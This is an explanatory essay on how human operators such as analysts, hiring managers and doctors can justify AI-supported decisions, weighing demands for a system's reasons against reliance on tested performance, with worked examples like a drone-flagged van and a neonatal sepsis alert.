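# Explanations for human operators who must justify AI-supported decisions to others

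## The operator between an AI system and the people who ask for reasons

Doctors, loan officers, caseworkers and intelligence analysts now use decision-support systems, which recommend, rank or predict while a person formally decides. That person may later have to defend the decision to someone who saw neither the system's output nor the evidence, such as a patient, a court or a commander. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research on making these outputs understandable to people. Much of it concerns whether to follow a recommendation. Defending the decision afterwards is a separate task that may require different information.

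In TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence*, David Gunning, who managed the explainable AI (XAI) programme at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), recalled an intelligence analyst telling him that machine-learning algorithms gave her recommendations on what to investigate. She had to put her own name on the recommendation that went forward, and if it was a mistake, she would take the blame, not the algorithm. Gunning made a similar point to The Washington Times (2018), saying that analysts sign without always understanding why the software raised a red flag, and that the software may have picked up a bias in training. The analyst's story describes the operator's position exactly, but it is a single second-hand remark from a man whose programme it helped to motivate, and it involves no actual mistake or inquiry.

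DARPA's explainable AI program at first addressed only part of the operator's problem. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a slide presentation for prospective contractors, listed six questions that a user has for an AI system: why it produced this output, why it didn't choose an alternative, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. In one of his test problems, an analyst searches a large amount of video, the software labels a clip "two trucks performing a loading activity", and the analyst decides whether to report it. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, add that such software often produces false alarms, which the analyst has to filter out. The six questions don't include any from the person who reads the analyst's report. In later DARPA slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, which also summarise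 user studies with 12,700 participants, Turek writes that explanations should help service members both decide and "justify actions taken", and that regulators need defensible decision patterns.

### Accountability, explanation and justification

The analyst is an operator, the person who receives an AI recommendation, decides whether to act on it and answers for the result. Her audience is everyone she must answer to, which may include a superior, an affected person, a court, a regulator or the public. Her account is what she tells them about how and why she made the decision. Accountability is the expectation that she will have to explain and justify the decision to an audience that can impose consequences.

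That last definition is close to the one Bovens gives in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of European governance that calls the two sides the actor and the forum. Bovens divides account-giving into three stages. The actor informs the forum about her conduct, the forum questions her, and the forum passes judgement, after which she may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* has the same sequence of answerability, debate and consequences. The consequences can be informal, like a ruined reputation, and they need not come from the forum itself. An ombudsman, for example, often exposes conduct that only a parliament can punish. Bovens also argues that transparency does not amount to accountability, because publishing information does not oblige anyone to scrutinise it. For an operator with an AI system, the questioning stage is the hardest. A printed explanation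 may be enough for the first stage, but she must still answer questions that its designers did not foresee. The questions may concern how she reached the decision (process accountability) or how it turned out (outcome accountability). Psychologists have studied this difference in experiments.

An explanation is information about why an AI system produced a particular output or how it generally behaves. A justification gives reasons why a decision was right or defensible, whatever caused the system's output. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that stops for a pedestrian. The stop is justified because it was the lawful and safe thing to do, and this justification leaves out how the software got from a camera image to the brakes. If the software had in fact mistaken the pedestrian's red coat for a stop sign, the stop would still be justified, but only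 the explanation would reveal that the car might not stop for the next pedestrian.

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) draws the same distinction between explanation and justification, since by its definition a justification need not describe the actual decision process. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which deals with reason-giving in law, instead treats explanation as a part of justification. The difference matters to the operator because, if every justification must contain an explanation, an operator who cannot say what led to the decision cannot give a complete justification. Even then, how much she must explain is disputed. The decision is hers, and the system's output is one of the things that led to it, but no definition settles whether she must also explain how the system produced that output.

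Justifications risk persuading people without informing them. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the field, gives the example of a system whose users learn only that it draws on the best physicians in the country. That may persuade them, but it doesn't tell them where the system fails.

Operators seem to want help justifying decisions at least as much as they want an explanation of how the AI works. Ferreira and Monteiro (2021), in *The human-AI relationship in decision-making*, discuss CheXplain, a prototype that helps physicians who are not radiologists read chest X-rays. Its designers found that physicians often looked for information from outside the image, such as how common a diagnosis is, the patient's history, or a contrasting X-ray. Ferreira and Monteiro suggest that an explanation of the AI's result "might be part of" the physician's justification, but their position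 paper does not test whether anyone justified a diagnosis better. Users interviewed for *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) wanted help explaining and justifying their documentation, and cared less about which features had influenced the algorithm. Doctors in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) wanted information for talking to spouses, children and holders of a medical power of attorney, and one wanted the price of medication next to the AI's output. What people say they want is weak evidence of what would help them under questioning, but it does suggest that the six DARPA questions leave something out.

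### The forms an explanation can take

An interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, is simple enough for a person to follow its computation. A system is opaque if its operator cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Deep neural networks are the typical example. Most explanations of opaque systems are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method or the system itself produces them after the output. Their value as evidence depends on their fidelity, which is how closely they match the process that produced the output.

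Five forms recur:

- Feature attribution scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. For an image the result is a heatmap, which a method called RISE, from Boston University, builds by varying the input and watching what happens to the output.
- A counterfactual names a change to the input that would have altered the output: without the tarpaulin, no flag.
- Similar examples set the case beside others. One DARPA project placed a scan that the software had classified as a collapsed lung next to images with and without the condition.
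- A global description covers the general behaviour of the model, including where it tends to fail, whereas the first three forms concern single outputs.
- A stated rationale is a passage of prose in which a language model gives reasons for its answer. It looks most like the account that an operator will have to give, and its fluency is no guarantee of fidelity.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales (2026)* takes aim at systems that simply assert an answer. Its subject is the matching of patients to clinical trials, where a language model can declare a patient eligible in one step. The alternative it proposes leaves the decision to a logic solver, a program that derives conclusions from formal constraints, and requires four outputs:

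DECIDE(*y*, *x*, Π) = (*d*, γ, ρ, δ)

The inputs are a specification of constraints *y*, a case *x* and a set of policies Π. The outputs are the decision *d* (eligible or ineligible), the trace γ of its derivation, the assumptions ρ behind the decision (which a user may override), and the pivotal conditions δ that would reverse the decision if changed. By definition δ is never empty, so the output always includes something that would have changed the decision. This approach suits eligibility rules, but probably not judgments such as whether a shape in grainy footage is a weapon.

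### What the law and official guidance ask for

In law the demand for explanation is narrower than one might expect. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, wrote for a Harvard working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists. They define an explanation as a description, in terms a human can interpret, of how a decision-maker took particular inputs and reached a particular conclusion. It should let an observer work out how far a given input influenced the result, and so answer at least one of three questions:

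- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or the reverse?

A court might want to know, for instance, whether a child's interests counted in a custody ruling, or whether race changed the outcome of a college admission. None of the three questions requires an explanation of how a model works internally. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think that AI systems can generally meet this standard, though doing so may sometimes be burdensome, and that for now they should meet roughly the standard that applies to humans.

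They also stress that explanations take time and that society does not demand one for every decision. Three things favour demanding one: the decision affected someone else, knowing about an error would be useful (for example, because someone could compensate the victim), and there is some reason to suspect an error. That reason can be a suspicious input, a baffling outcome or a decision-maker with something to gain. Under strict liability, as in American product law, the injured person recovers damages without anyone asking how the manufacturer reached its design decision. So an operator or her employer may owe compensation even when nobody needs her explanation.

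British guidance spreads the net wider. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* comes from the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, and the national institute for data science and AI. Leslie and Briggs (2021), in *Explaining decisions made with AI*, a workbook of the same title, date the guidance to May 2020 and point out that it is not a statutory code. The ICO placed it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. It distinguishes six types of explanation:

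- *rationale*: the reasons that led to the decision, in accessible and non-technical form;
- *responsibility*: who develops, manages and runs the system, and whom to contact for a human review;
- *data*: which data went into the decision, and how;
- *fairness*: the steps taken against bias, and whether this individual received equitable treatment;
- *safety and performance*: the steps taken to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust;
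- *impact*: the steps taken to consider and monitor effects on the individual and on society.

The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* divides each type of explanation into a process-based side, which demonstrates good governance of the system, and an outcome-based side, which concerns the particular decision. Its stated audiences include staff who must relay a decision to the person affected. Where human judgement plays a meaningful part, the organisation must make clear how and why the human reached that judgement with the AI's help. It should also train staff to avoid automation bias, which means relying on an automated cue instead of checking for oneself, and so missing its errors and omissions. Of the six types, mainly rationale requires an account of how the model turned inputs into an output. An organisation could supply much of the rest from test results, data records and a list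 of who does what.

### An invented case: the grey van

A system scans drone footage of a town and flags a grey van as probably carrying munitions. The analyst watches the clip, sees men loading long cylinders under a tarpaulin, and recommends that a patrol stop the van. At the stop a soldier shoots the driver, and the cylinders turn out to hold cooking gas. The analyst's superior asks whether she should have signed the recommendation, an investigator tries to establish what happened, and the driver's family want to know why he was singled out.

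| Question | What she needs in order to act | To answer her superior | To answer an investigator | To answer the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why this vehicle? | Which part of the picture raised the score, so that she can look there herself | The signs she saw, and why they met the unit's threshold | The stored footage, the score, the software version and any explanation on her screen at the time | In plain words, what the analyst took the van for, and on what grounds |
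| Why not others? | Whether similar vans scored nearly as high | Why the patrol went to this van first | Scores for comparable vehicles, and the feature that separated them | Whether his district or ethnic group played a part |
| How often is the system right? | The share of flags that prove correct in conditions like today's | The same figure, and proof that she knew it when she signed | Who tested the system, on what footage, and how far the conditions matched | How often it has pointed at innocent people |
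| What did she check herself? | Which checks she has time for | What she checked and what she left out | A timed log of what she opened and when she decided | Whether a person did more than accept the flag |
| What would have changed her mind? | What to look for before signing | The point at which she would have held back | Whether the decisive fact was available to her then | Whether anyone could have seen that he was harmless, and what will now change |

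The third row is easy to get wrong. Suppose testers ran the system on 10,050 vehicles, of which 50 carried munitions, and it flagged 40 of those 50 along with 1 percent of the other 10,000. It sorted 9,940 vehicles correctly, or nearly 99 percent, but only 40 of its 140 flags were right, or two in seven. That may be good enough for deciding which clips to watch, but an analyst who had heard only the 99 percent figure would unintentionally mislead the family.

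The question in the last row covers two different counterfactuals, one about the model and one about the analyst. Blurring the cylinders might have brought the score below the threshold, and a good explanation method could find that out. But what would have changed the analyst's mind may be something else, perhaps a call to the local gas distributor, and no method applied to the model can discover that. The fourth row is also wholly outside the system's reasoning. The investigator's column depends on saved records. If nobody saved the heatmap the analyst used, a later inquiry can't examine it, and a new one from an updated model would explain a different system.

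Views differ on which parts of the table matter most. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence*, hold that an operator can be responsible for her decision only if she has an explanation of the system's recommendation available, ideally one that gives reasons. Others think that tested performance is enough. If the system has proved reliable in conditions like those of the decision, the operator may rely on that record and cite it, even if no one can explain the particular output. A third view is that records of what happened, and review by someone with the power to correct it, matter more than explanations. This view can draw on *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) and *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (2025), which warn that explainability does not settle questions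 of responsibility by itself.

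## The case for requiring the system's reasons

People who ask an operator to defend a decision usually want to hear what spoke in its favour. If she relied on an AI system's recommendation, she may be unable to tell them unless she knows what the recommendation rested on. Those who would require the system's reasons start from this point, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever answers for a decision owes her audience reasons for it.
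2. These have to be the reasons she acted on. A good reason that occurs to her afterwards may show that the decision was right, but not that she decided well.
3. An operator who follows an opaque output has acted on a single consideration, namely that the system recommended it.
4. That consideration tells the audience nothing about the case. She could say the same of any van, job applicant or tumour, and nobody can question her further on it.
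5. The audience must then either blame her for a flaw that she could neither see nor correct, or excuse her. If it excuses her, there is often nobody else who is properly responsible for that decision.
6. Neither result is acceptable when a decision can do serious harm. She must therefore have the system's reasons for the case at hand before she decides.

The first step adds little to the meaning of "responsibility", which *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation* (2020) minimally defines as being answerable for something. The second step distinguishes answering for a decision from merely defending it. If the analyst in the grey van case later learned that the driver had once smuggled weapons, that might help justify the stop, but she couldn't claim it as her reason for recommending it. The third step is the first to be seriously disputed.

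### Why a human in the loop is not enough

The philosophers Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith give the fullest defence of the claim about blame in *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence*. They call a person responsible when blame or praise would be fitting. They distinguish this from answerability, the ability to cite one's reasons, but say the explanations they propose would secure both. In their main example, a personnel manager, Herbert, uses a hiring system that ranks a Black woman, April, too low because of her race and gender.

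One reason that someone must be to blame is that the prospect of blame makes Herbert more careful. The other is justice. If April can blame nobody, she is in the same position as someone hurt by a natural disaster, even though many people built and ran the system that harmed her. Baum and colleagues admit that a critic might settle for less, such as a person who can state his reasons and regret them, but they think April should also be able to resent the decision and demand amends.

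If the system rejected April automatically, its developers and the firm that bought it could at most be indirectly responsible, meaning responsible for an earlier fault that led to the harm. But perhaps nobody was at fault. Good testing can miss a bias that appears only when several features combine, and even the best possible hiring system may treat a few applicants unfairly. So Baum and colleagues want a human in the loop who sees each recommendation and makes the decision.

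But Herbert's presence isn't enough to make him responsible, because responsibility also has an epistemic condition: people are directly responsible for an act only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. Someone who turns on a light and, through a freak fault in the wiring, electrocutes the neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April. But if the system is accredited and he has good grounds to think it unbiased, he isn't in a position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he isn't responsible for that. An explanation could change this even if the system never used race directly. If it named April's college, hobbies and postcode as decisive, Herbert might notice that the college is historically Black and compare her with similar candidates.

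If ignorance excuses Herbert, an operator who fears blame has a motive not to ask for explanations. Baum and colleagues can reply that people are to blame for ignorance they should have remedied, and that Herbert is excused only because the accreditation gave him good reason to be confident. The excuse would therefore weaken as operators learned that accredited systems can be biased. It would also be little help to an operator whose superior blames her anyway, which is the other half of the fifth step.

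### When the operator and the system disagree

Baum and colleagues' second argument doesn't depend on hidden bias. Suppose Herbert reads the ten best applications himself and puts April in his top three, citing her experience, her grades at Yale, a foreign language and work abroad. The system leaves her out. His reasons are good but not conclusive. The system may be biased, or it may have picked up a pattern he missed, for instance that people with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation he cannot tell which, so whatever he decides is arbitrary.

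They present this as a dilemma. When the person and the system agree, the recommendation is pointless because he would have made the same decision anyway. When they disagree and his own reasons are inconclusive, the recommendation could improve his decision, but he cannot decide responsibly without an explanation.

Both halves of the argument are somewhat overstated. Suppose that Herbert is right about whether applicants like April belong on the shortlist 70 percent of the time and the system is right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors. When they agree, they are right about 95 percent of the time, so agreement is useful. When they disagree, the system is right in 27 cases out of 34, so Herbert has good reason to defer to it. Baum and colleagues concede in a footnote that a track record can sometimes break the tie. They answer that the two records may be equally good (at 80 percent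 each, Herbert and the system are equally likely to be right when they disagree) and that a record is hard to establish in hiring, because it is hard to tell whether anyone has found the best applicant.

### Reasons rather than causes

A full causal history of the system's output would list the numbers that a network multiplied and added, and Herbert could not weigh any of them against April's work experience. Baum and colleagues therefore ask for explanations that give reasons. They distinguish normative reasons, which are facts that really favour an action, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations someone relied on, whether true or false. If spinach is a poor source of iron, a person who eats it for the iron has a motivating reason that explains the meal but does not justify it. Operators need the system's motivating reasons because they must check those reasons for mistakes.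 The system does not have to be aware of anything to have such reasons, since a piece of information counts as its reason if it plays the right part in producing the recommendation.

Such reasons let Herbert find out what kind of disagreement he has with the system. It may be about a fact he can look up, such as how many years April has worked, or about how the same facts should count. Baum and colleagues imagine that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. In the system's output, the bribe cancels the value of the degree and also counts against April's integrity. Herbert, who has few scruples, agrees about the degree but thinks a rich and well-connected family would be an asset to the firm. He would learn from a counterfactual explanation only that the system would have recommended April without the bribe. He would not learn whether the bribe counted against her, which he rejects, or merely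 removed a point in her favour, which he accepts. He needs to know which considerations counted for and against her, which ones weakened or cancelled others, and how strongly.

It is unclear whether real systems can give their reasons. Baum and colleagues call their hiring system an oversimplified toy, since real ones may depend on millions of parameters and may contain no process that resembles reasoning. They suggest building a simpler model that gives much the same recommendations for similar inputs, and taking the reasons from that. But they also require an explanation to name the information that actually contributed to the output, and the simpler model's reasons may not do this. Two models can agree on every application like April's and still weigh different information, in which case Herbert would be answering for reasons the system didn't use. Misleading explanations are a large part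 of the case for relying on records instead.

Their conclusion is also narrower than the sixth step. They say that reason-giving explanations are often the most suitable way to secure responsibility, but they allow exceptions for low stakes and extreme time pressure. They leave the question of legal accountability open. They would accept self-driving cars that nobody can answer for directly if the cars were clearly safer than human drivers, but they would not make the same exception for lethal autonomous weapons.

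### Two arguments from results

Someone who cares only about good outcomes may not mind if blame has nowhere to land. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, tries to meet this critic on the critic's own terms. His first argument is that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because a person stands between the output and the result. For a yes-or-no question the arithmetic is short. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *f* the share of its correct outputs that the operator follows, and *r* the share of its wrong outputs that she rejects. The share of correct decisions is

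*af* + (1 − *a*)*r*

If a system is right 90 percent of the time, and its operator follows 80 percent of its correct outputs and catches half of its errors, together they are right 77 percent of the time. With a system that is right only 80 percent of the time, they would be right 84 percent of the time if the operator followed 90 percent of the correct outputs and caught 60 percent of the errors. Buijsman cites an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which people scored 55.5 percent alone and 53.9 percent with help from a system that was 86 percent accurate. He thinks explanations could help operators follow more correct outputs by showing that a system relies on sensible features, and catch more errors by making them easier to find.

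So far the common methods have mostly failed to do either, as he acknowledges. He replies that participants who saw these explanations had not understood the system, since they were no better at predicting its outputs, so the studies offer little evidence about what real understanding would achieve. This is a fair reading, but it excludes most of the available evidence, and the hopeful claim then depends on a handful of studies that used explanations tailored to the task.

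Buijsman's second argument concerns complaints about wrong decisions, since each successful complaint is a chance to repair the procedure. Access to the data may be enough to contest an error in the data, but someone who accepts the data and objects to how the system combined them has to know how it did so. One proposal would let people suggest a different dividing line between acceptance and refusal and have the system test it against the existing one. Buijsman objects that nobody knows exactly where an opaque system's existing line is.

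Information about the system as a whole, such as its aims, error rates and known biases, lets people protest against its use. But a system that is acceptable overall can still get one person's case wrong, and the operator then has to give that person something specific to dispute.

The argument that reasons help engineers repair a system is weaker. Engineers can sometimes diagnose a fault from the pattern of errors alone, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light. Even when they know the cause, often all they can do is retrain the system on other data, and Buijsman grants that hoping for precise fixes may be partly wishful thinking. He also accepts that if an opaque system leads to better decisions despite its opacity, the argument from results gives no reason to reject it.

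### What a doctor can tell a patient

In medicine, the person hearing the justification often has their own decision to make. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch assume a future system that is more accurate and better informed than any doctor. On that assumption, a doctor should defer to it, other things being equal, as a general practitioner defers to a specialist in reading a scan. But they argue that a doctor who defers gives up sharing information and deliberating with the patient as a partner, which patient-centred medicine requires.

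Their patient, Mary, learns that she has a 92 percent risk of developing an aggressive breast cancer. The network drew on hundreds of variables, and no researcher can explain the correlation. When Mary asks why her risk is so high, her doctor can only cite the system's accuracy. In a second version, the system ranks treatments and puts the removal of both breasts first, but Mary would much prefer a hormonal treatment that it ranks low. The doctor can discuss side effects and her values with her, but cannot tell her why her preferred treatment ranked so low. Chan, another philosopher, also argues that black-box systems compromise proper patient care.

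Mary's choice may already be informed, since she knows the odds, the side effects and what she wants. Doctors also prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody understands, though Bjerring and Busch reply that doctors can at least describe the people in the trials. Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, argues that rigorous validation of the model can provide much of the explainability that patients and doctors need. The best argument for giving Mary the system's reasons is that they would let her check whether the ranking fits her, which validation on thousands of other women can't do. If the hormonal treatment scored low because many patients stop taking the tablets, and she is sure she would keep taking them, she has grounds to discount the score.

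Bjerring and Busch add that Mary may come to see the system, rather than the doctor, as the expert, because the doctor has the same grounds for trusting it as Mary does and is equally unable to explain it. They admit that their cases are extreme and that many medical systems will be less opaque.

### Reasons of the operator's own

The weakest step is the third, which says that an operator who follows an opaque output has nothing else to offer. Often she does. The analyst saw men loading long cylinders under a tarpaulin. If that was enough for a stop by her unit's standards, she can defend her recommendation without knowing what raised the van's score. Baum and colleagues leave room for this, since their dilemma arises only when the operator's own reasons are inconclusive. Buijsman goes further and concludes that the decision must be explainable but the system need not be, provided that people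 decide on grounds of their own. He offers three examples:

- A system for suspected sepsis proposes hypotheses and further tests, and leaves the diagnosis to the doctors, who can explain it from the test results.
- A health insurer's system pays high-scoring claims automatically and sends the rest to an employee, who assesses them without AI help and can explain any refusal.
- In a Swedish breast-screening trial, a radiologist and an AI system read each scan independently, and a flag from either sends the woman for further examination.

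These designs are sensible, but people may still have to explain things that depend on the opaque output. If only the AI system flags a scan, the radiologist who saw nothing wrong cannot tell the woman why the hospital has called her back. Doctors can explain a sepsis diagnosis from the tests they ran, but they may not be able to explain why they left out the test that would have mattered. The analyst can say what she saw in the clip, but to tell the family why anyone was watching that van, someone would have to explain the flag. She may also have seen munitions in those cylinders because a flag led her to expect them.

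If she would have made the same recommendation without the flag, her own reasons can be enough to explain it. Otherwise, the flag changed her decision, and an account that mentions only the cylinders leaves out part of why she acted.

In the remaining case, the output draws on something the operator cannot check, such as the pattern of early departures or Mary's 92 percent. The operator then has no adequate reasons of her own, and overruling the system would throw away what makes it useful. Proponents reply that the system's reasons are most valuable in this case. Once Herbert knows that the low ranking rests on a forecast that April will leave early, he can ask her about her plans, consider whether a short stay would matter in this post, and find out whether the law lets him use such a forecast. Knowing the reason also gives April something to contest.

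This reply only partly works. The explanation tells Herbert which claim he is relying on, but he still needs evidence that people like April really do leave early, and that would have to come from some kind of test on data about past employees. Some reasons may also give him nothing to examine. Bjerring and Busch imagine a network that has merged education, distance to work, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy into one predictive feature. A doctor could accurately repeat that list to Mary and be no better able to answer her. For such systems, strictly requiring reasons amounts to banning people from following the system in serious cases. Buijsman does not go as far as a ban, but he would avoid systems whose output is nearly the same as the decision itself, and give opaque ones a supporting role.

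## The case for relying on tested performance

Even if Herbert knew that the hiring system had marked April down as likely to leave early, he would still have to find out how often such forecasts come true. People who think tested performance is enough would have him start there. They argue that he must justify his decision to rely on the system in this kind of case, and that he can do so with evidence of how often it is right in such cases, without knowing why it produced this output. An error rate is also an explanation in a broad sense, because it describes how the system generally behaves, so this view drops only the demand to explain the single output.

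### Aspirin, statins and a hammer

*Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024), a survey of ethical risks and benefits, compares AI to aspirin and statins, which doctors have used without understanding how they work because clinical trials showed that patients benefited. It also compares AI to a hammer, since nobody asks how a hammer works, only whether the person using it did a good job. Both comparisons rest on the distinction between explaining a decision and justifying it. The justification matters most to a patient, namely that the treatment serves something she values, such as a longer life, and that adequate research supports it.

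The ethicist Alex John London goes further. In passages quoted in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025), he argues that medicine knows so little about causes that doctors routinely make decisions with no theory behind them, and that rigorous tests are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain their results. For example, surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer returning. They could have sincerely given patients this clear reason for the operation, but a series of trials later showed that the theory was false.

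The comparison with drugs makes AI seem somewhat better tested than it is. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* itself points out that AI systems don't have to go through randomised trials, and that clinics have adopted software for selecting IVF embryos without any such trial comparing it with human embryologists. It recommends testing the system together with its users, since the result depends on both. The comparison with a hammer is worse, because anyone can see whether the nail went in, but a doctor who gives antibiotics after a warning may never learn whether the patient would have fallen ill without them.

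### What makes a system reliable

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, call their version of the view computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing an output if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. More formally:

P(next results trustworthy | reliable system) > P(next results trustworthy | earlier results were an unreliable system's luck)

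A run of correct results that came from luck is no reason to trust the next one. Evidence that a system is reliable rather than lucky comes from four sources: checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether a result is an artefact of the model, the history of successful and failed uses, and expert judgement.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot replace this evidence. The method that draws a heatmap is another algorithm, so a doctor needs grounds for believing that the heatmap matches what the first system did. An explanation of the heatmap method would raise the same problem. This argument shows that post-hoc explanations need testing, but tested ones may still be useful. It is weak against an interpretable model, because the doctor can follow the model's computation directly. Durán and Jongsma also include transparency in their list of indicators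 and call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism doesn't require it.

A high score is not enough either. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a measure where 1 means perfect separation. When they assigned the labels at random, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so it had apparently found a real pattern in the original photographs. Durán argues that no score, however good, justifies believing that a man is a criminal because of his face, and that reliability also depends on sound scientific practice and scrutiny by other researchers. This is right, but a police officer who knew only the score, and not that the system judges by faces, could not raise this objection. So the operator needs to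 know what data goes in and what the labels mean, even if she doesn't know how the system turns the data into a label.

A reliable output also doesn't settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma imagine a system that predicts late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in preterm babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would wait for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects. The same prediction supports both choices, so the doctor must add her own judgement. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, begin their reply with this difference between being justified in believing an output and being justified in acting on it. They find some of the reliabilist arguments compelling but still see reasons to fear black-box algorithms.

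### An account of a sepsis alert

An account based on performance would contain the validation study, the error rates for similar cases, evidence that the case lies within the tested range, current monitoring data, and the operator's own checks. In the following example, which uses invented figures, a doctor has given a preterm baby antibiotics after an alert. The blood culture grew nothing, and the parents want to know why she treated a child who was probably not infected.

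> I started your daughter on antibiotics at 2.40 a.m., after the ward's system warned of sepsis. I don't know which readings raised the score. Three hospitals tested this version on 2,000 preterm babies. It gave a warning for 160 of the 200 who developed sepsis and for 180 of the 1,800 who didn't. Your daughter was born at 27 weeks, so I went by the results for the 500 babies born before 30 weeks. Among them, it caught 80 of 100 infections and gave 60 false alarms, so four warnings in seven were right. The study covered babies of her age and weight, on the monitors we use. It left out babies who had had surgery, and she has had none. On our ward last quarter, 15 of 28 warnings were right, close to the study's figure, and the system missed four infections. I checked the sensors and examined her. Her heart had slowed more often than the night before. Her temperature and first blood test were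 normal, but that doesn't rule out an early infection. I took blood for a culture but didn't wait for the result, because sepsis can become dangerous within hours and I thought a short course of antibiotics was the smaller risk. Another doctor might have waited. If a sensor had been loose, I would have fixed it and watched her first. I stopped the antibiotics after 36 hours, when the culture was still clear.

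The doctor is defending a decision made at stated odds, not claiming that the baby was infected. As Blackman and Veerapen note, good decisions can have bad outcomes. But she is answerable for more than the outcome. According to *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, doctors are to blame if they fail to evaluate a system's performance, fail to communicate its risks and alternatives, or use it where they shouldn't. This partly answers the worry that nobody is responsible for an opaque recommendation, since the doctor is responsible for relying on it.

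The account may use the same evidence twice. The doctor treats the slowing heart as support for the warning, but the system may have raised the score because of that same slowing. Better statistics about the system alone would not fix this problem. The doctor could learn from an explanation whether her check was independent. Alternatively, a trial could measure how often doctors and the system together make the right decision, which would include the effect of any overlap.

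She also had to choose a comparison group. Among all the babies in the study, 47 percent of warnings were right, compared with 57 percent among those born before 30 weeks. A narrower group might resemble the baby more closely, but it would contain fewer cases and give a less certain figure. Sometimes there is no usable figure. The model behind DermAssist, Google's app for skin conditions, had only 46 images of the darkest skin type among 16,530 training samples, and one among 4,146 validation samples. Nobody can derive an error rate from one image, so a doctor would have to admit that the system's performance for patients with such skin was unknown.

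### Claims and rebuttals in the clinical debate

Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI has to be explainable. They sorted the arguments into nine themes and paired quotations from different writers as claim and rebuttal, then added their own judgement. They found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. Four of the themes bear directly on what an operator can say:

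| Theme | Claim | Rebuttal | The reviewers' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Doctors already prescribe drugs, such as lithium, whose mechanism is unclear | They at least know which factors they weighed in prescribing them | They can also compare a patient with the people in an opaque system's training data |
| Consent | Patients need to understand how a recommendation came about | Consent has only ever required knowledge of risks and benefits | An opaque output is no worse an obstacle than a diagnosis with no known cause |
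| Justice | Patients must be able to understand and appeal against decisions | Hospitals can offer good reasons and a chance to object without an explainable tool | The claim tells against opaque systems that decide alone, but not against those that advise a person |
| Due diligence | A doctor cannot defend a decision whose basis she could not examine | What counts is whether she acted with reasonable skill and care | She can use the output as she uses a clinical guideline, as one consideration among several |

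They conclude that none of the arguments made so far shows that explanations are necessary when a clinician makes the decision. For treatment recommendations, they argue that a doctor either has other knowledge to draw on, and can explain her choice without the system's reasons, or has none, and couldn't assess those reasons anyway. But a doctor with no view of her own about the best treatment could still assess some of the reasons, for example by noticing that the recommendation rests on an allergy the patient doesn't have.

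The comparison with guidelines is also weaker than it looks. Blackman and Veerapen point out that about half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, but a doctor can usually read what the experts thought and how weak they considered the evidence to be. Blackman and Veerapen's conclusion also depends on clinicians thinking critically about the AI's output, yet they cite findings that clinicians struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones. They use these findings to argue against expecting explanations to help doctors catch errors, but the findings count equally against relying on doctors' unaided judgement to do so.

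### Does a rate say anything about one case?

The parents asked about their daughter, but four in seven is a rate for a group. Legal philosophers discuss a similar problem with purely statistical evidence. In their example, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard, and nobody can tell which one took no part. Any given prisoner is 99 percent likely to be guilty, yet most people think a court should not convict him on that basis. They would accept the word of an eyewitness who is right 95 percent of the time, even though the risk of error is higher.

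One plausible diagnosis is that the prisoner was in the yard whether or not he attacked the guard, so his presence there doesn't help distinguish him from the innocent man. The eyewitness is 19 times as likely to accuse a guilty prisoner as an innocent one (95 percent against 5). The sepsis alert is more like the eyewitness's accusation than the prisoner's presence in the yard. Among babies born before 30 weeks, it went off for 80 percent of those who were infected and 15 percent of the others, so it is about five times as likely for an infected baby. It also responds to measurements of the individual baby. Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, likewise argue that some probabilities computed by software are not bare statistical evidence and can meet a court's standard of proof.

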